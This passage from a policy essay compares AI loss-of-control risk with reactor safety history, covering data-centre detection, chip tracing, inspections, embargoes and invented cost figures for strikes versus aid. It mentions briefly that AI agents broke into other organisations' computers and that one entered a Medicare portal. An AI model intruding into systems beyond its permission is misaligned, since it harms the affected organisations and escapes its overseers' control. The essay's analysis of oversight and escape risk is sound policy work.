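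The law on self-defence is much the same for AI as for reactors, but a data centre has weaker protection than a nuclear power station because the special rule against releasing radioactivity does not cover data centres. Leading AI companies have also partnered with defence contractors, as Fujimoto and Benz note, so in wartime an attacker could more easily claim that a data centre was a military target. For now, custom is probably a stronger restraint than law. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments regard training an AI system as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable.

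Governments have had far more public warning about losing control of AI than they had about the RBMK reactor before Chernobyl. They could still notice a particular accident too late, as OpenAI did in Australia.

### What can outsiders see?

An AI accident gives off nothing like the fallout that revealed the Chernobyl accident to other countries, so a foreign government would have to look for the data centres where one might happen.

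Large AI data centers are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, need about 130 megawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that satellites can generally pick out a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, which uses about 10 megawatts. Such a site needs cooling towers or large chillers that would be unusual on a building of its size.

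The 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a single test, in which a computer program found every larger data centre in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site a tenth that size can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Intelligence agencies may do better than the program.

Counting chips also leaves gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, but about a million chips might still be unaccounted for. They could not rule out that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips would escape notice.

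*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller sites, which makes hidden sites harder to find. A secret site would also need electricity, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a reactor like those on aircraft carriers might supply it.

Finding a data center does not show what the AI inside it can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had built R1 with much less money and equipment than its American rivals used, and the model's success surprised senior American officials. A government that judged progress by counting chips would have underestimated the company.

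The opposite mistake is just as possible. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. If the United States then sabotaged the project, it would start a conflict because of a misreading.

AI is closer to the laboratory cases in that outsiders may know where a facility is and still be unable to establish what happened inside, as with the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

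### Does anyone have a safer design to offer?

Western engineers could offer RBMK owners safety equipment long used in the West, and help finishing reactors of a design the engineers thought better.

No AI developer can yet demonstrate a design that would stay under control as it became far more capable. If the United States offered China its methods for controlling AI, those methods would come from companies whose own agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. The methods may still be better than nothing, but the United States could not point to decades of safe operation.

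Sharing some AI safety techniques would also make the recipient's AI more powerful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The technique can discourage dangerous answers, but it can just as easily teach loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party. Developers can use a test of whether a model can hack computers to train a model to hack better. Research on how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs that are no safer.

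RAND also warns that "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage a rival to drive faster. It notes that the United States shared the technology behind permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union but withheld it from Pakistan, partly because it feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, owners of Soviet-designed reactors wanted to run them for longer after repairs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a model of an AI race in which spending on safety can increase the danger because developers then release less mature systems sooner.

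RAND considers the objection that Chinese researchers would soon discover these techniques anyway, but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter. It therefore prefers cooperation on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. That advice makes sense for a government that fears both Chinese power and Chinese accidents, but one that feared only accidents would have much less reason to withhold its best safety methods.

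### The cost comparison with AI figures

The earlier comparison of waiting, aid and a strike used invented figures for a reactor with a 1 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. Suppose instead that a rival's AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 over the same period. As before, aid costs 0.1 and halves the danger, and $R$ is the harm from retaliation, lost trade and lost friends. Bombing the data centre releases nothing harmful, and we assume for now that it ends the project permanently.

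The expected loss is then 10 with waiting and 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 with aid. The loss from the strike is $R$, which covers retaliation and other consequences, so the strike looks best only if $R$ is less than 5.1. For the unfuelled reactor, the limit was 0.6.

More generally, let $P$ be the chance of the loss $L$ over the period, $a$ the cost of aid, $f$ the share of the danger that aid removes and $g$ the share that a strike removes. A strike costs less than aid if

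$$R < a + (g - f)PL.$$

It must also cost less than waiting, which requires $R < gPL$. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Wait | Aid | Strike | Strike is cheapest if $R$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 5.1 | $R$ | 5.1 |
| Chance of loss is 1 per cent | 1 | 0.6 | $R$ | 0.6 |
| Chance of loss is 50 per cent | 50 | 25.1 | $R$ | 25.1 |
| Loss is 1,000 | 100 | 50.1 | $R$ | 50.1 |
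| Aid removes only a tenth of the danger | 10 | 9.1 | $R$ | 9.1 |
| Aid speeds up the rival and raises the danger by a fifth | 10 | 12.1 | $R$ | 10 |
| Strike removes only half of the danger | 10 | 5.1 | 5 + $R$ | 0.1 |
| Strike delays the project by one year out of ten | 10 | 5.1 | 9 + $R$ | Never |

The case for a strike depends heavily on whether it ends the danger or only postpones it. If the rival rebuilds within a year and the risk is the same every year, the attacker has removed only a tenth of the danger over ten years and has made an enemy. Aid would then be the better choice even if nobody retaliated. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), identifies the key assumption in its discussion of force, which is that stopping a project forestalls smarter-than-human AI.

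A delay could be worth more if governments used it for safety research. If the extra year of research halved the remaining danger, the loss from a strike would be 4.5 + $R$, the lowest of any option when $R$ was below 0.6. But an attack would make joint research harder to start.

The figures so far leave out fear of the rival's power. If the rival is certain to dominate its neighbours unless it loses control, and domination would also mean a loss of 100 for them, then the loss is 100 from waiting and 100.1 from aid. A strike that ended the project would look best at any $R$ below 100. The accident risk hardly affects the decision, so a government that attacked could truthfully say it feared an accident even though fear of domination had decided the matter.

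All these figures are invented, and expert estimates of the real chance of losing control vary far more than the range in the table, so the calculation cannot justify a strike. It does show that the disagreements that matter most are about how likely loss of control is, whether aid works, and whether the effects of a strike would last.

### Which tools would carry over?

Early notification of accidents applies fairly well to AI because it requires little of states. The Soviet Union accepted it after Chernobyl while still a rival of the United States, and the American-Chinese channel for AI incidents follows the same idea. The promise was useful for reactors partly because radiation detectors abroad would soon reveal an accident that a state had not reported. An AI accident is easier to hide, and its developer may not know that it has happened.

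RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, and thought that American officials could learn from China's experience. China may therefore have more information about incidents to report than the United States.

Inspection visits depended on the owner's invitation and on equipment that engineers knew how to judge. A team at Kozloduy could inspect the plant and read the operating procedures. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how inspectors might monitor a data centre with tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of the owner's declared work. If the inspectors still had doubts, the operator could cut power to the whole building.

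They expect such a system to work, but they considered only technical feasibility and set aside law, commerce and sovereignty, which were the obstacles in the earlier cases. The United States opposed compulsory reactor standards on grounds of sovereignty, and China refused audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

Inspectors who learned how a rival trained its models might help their own country copy the methods. The rival would have a stronger objection to inspections than any the owner of an RBMK reactor could raise. States would therefore find inspections easier to accept if inspectors checked something narrow, such as whether a site was running a very large training job, without learning how the job worked.

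Conditional aid worked best where a fairly poor owner wanted to join the EU, could close a reactor visibly, and had other sources of electricity. The leading AI developers meet few of these conditions. They are rich, nobody has a proven safer system to sell them, and a promise not to train a model is harder to check than a promise to shut a reactor. An agreement could pay for steps that outsiders can verify, as the European Commission paid for tests on the steel of Kozloduy 1.

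Conditional aid might suit countries that do not yet have advanced AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes proposals, inspired by Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, to share the benefits of AI with states that accept safety rules and to restrict chip supplies to the rest. A country that could use a foreign AI service cheaply would have less reason to train a risky system of its own. But it would depend on a foreign supplier, and Lithuania's experience of Russian oil and gas shows why a government might refuse such an offer.

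Market bans work only if the owner needs the market. Lithuania refused to buy electricity from Astravets, but Belarus still started a second reactor there. A ban on a foreign AI product could cost its maker more, since AI companies sell worldwide. But the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal system that nobody in Australia had bought. A ban would not keep out such a system, or put pressure on a secret government project that sells nothing.

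Cutting off research money did little in Wuhan, because the American grant was a small part of the institute's resources. AI developers in rival countries depend even less on foreign grants, but many depend on foreign chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three companies make the fast memory used in AI chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors. Refusing to supply chips therefore puts much more pressure on developers than any funding cut did in the laboratory cases.

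A chip embargo has two weaknesses. It does not affect chips that the rival already has, and developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. An embargo meant to prevent AI accidents also slows the rival's economy and armed forces, so the rival has good reason to doubt that safety is the motive.

### Between two great powers

If the United States and China feared each other's AI, the threat of retaliation would be the main restraint on a strike. Suppose a nuclear war would also count as a loss of 100 and retaliation did no other harm. With the starting figures, a strike would look worthwhile only if it carried less than about a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war. If the strike removed only half the danger, the chance would have to be below 0.1 per cent. Few leaders could be that confident that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would not start a nuclear war.

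Sabotage would be more tempting because the attacker might escape blame. The reactor record offers the least reassurance about sabotage. It contains no known cases, but in none of the situations it covers did a powerful rival stand to gain so much.

A great power that attacked a rival's AI project would still face the risk from its own. Suppose that the American and Chinese projects each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing the same global loss, for a combined chance of 19 per cent. If one government destroyed the other's project and continued with its own, the chance would fall only to 10 per cent, whereas an agreement to stop both would remove it. Each government would give up the benefits it expected, but neither would have to trust the other to become safe while racing ahead. Such an agreement would be difficult because each government would need to check the other's data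 centres, including any undeclared ones.

Cooperation on reactors grew when the Cold War ended, whereas relations between China and the United States are now worsening. According to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security organisation, the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed official cooperation in this area. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

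If the two governments cannot cooperate officially on guarding nuclear material, they are unlikely to exchange detailed AI safety methods soon. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American help with nuclear safety, which appears in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that complex technologies required much more trust than simple ones. Notification and talks between experts require less trust than aid does, so they are the tools most likely to survive.

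### When a strong state faces a weak one

The record gives less reason to expect restraint toward a weak state that was about to build a very capable AI. That state would resemble Iraq in 1981 more than Cuba in 1992, because a stronger state would fear both its intentions and its mistakes, and bombing the site would release nothing.

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on advanced AI development. He wrote that its members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a non-member country broke its limits. He feared that AI would escape human control, so such a strike would be a response to accident risk.

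The starting figures support him if the consequences of an attack are small. Suppose that attacking a weak state would bring the attacker a loss of only 2, from retaliation and lost friends. A strike that ended the project would then bring a smaller total loss than aid, which totals 5.1. But the comparison leaves out pressure. If refusing to supply chips brought a loss of 0.5 and removed nine-tenths of the danger, its total would be 1.5, less than the strike's.

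This leverage is stronger than any the United States had over Cuba, which could turn to Russia for a reactor. A weak state cannot make advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not expect anyone to build a secret factory for them in the next few years. The leverage could still fail if another great power supplied the chips, much as a Czech-Russian consortium offered to finish Slovakia's reactors when the European bank's terms were too strict. It will also weaken if dangerous systems come to need less computing power, because a country could then use chips bought for other purposes.

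A government that relied on computers rented from a foreign cloud company would be easier to stop without bombing, because the company could refuse the job or switch the computers off.
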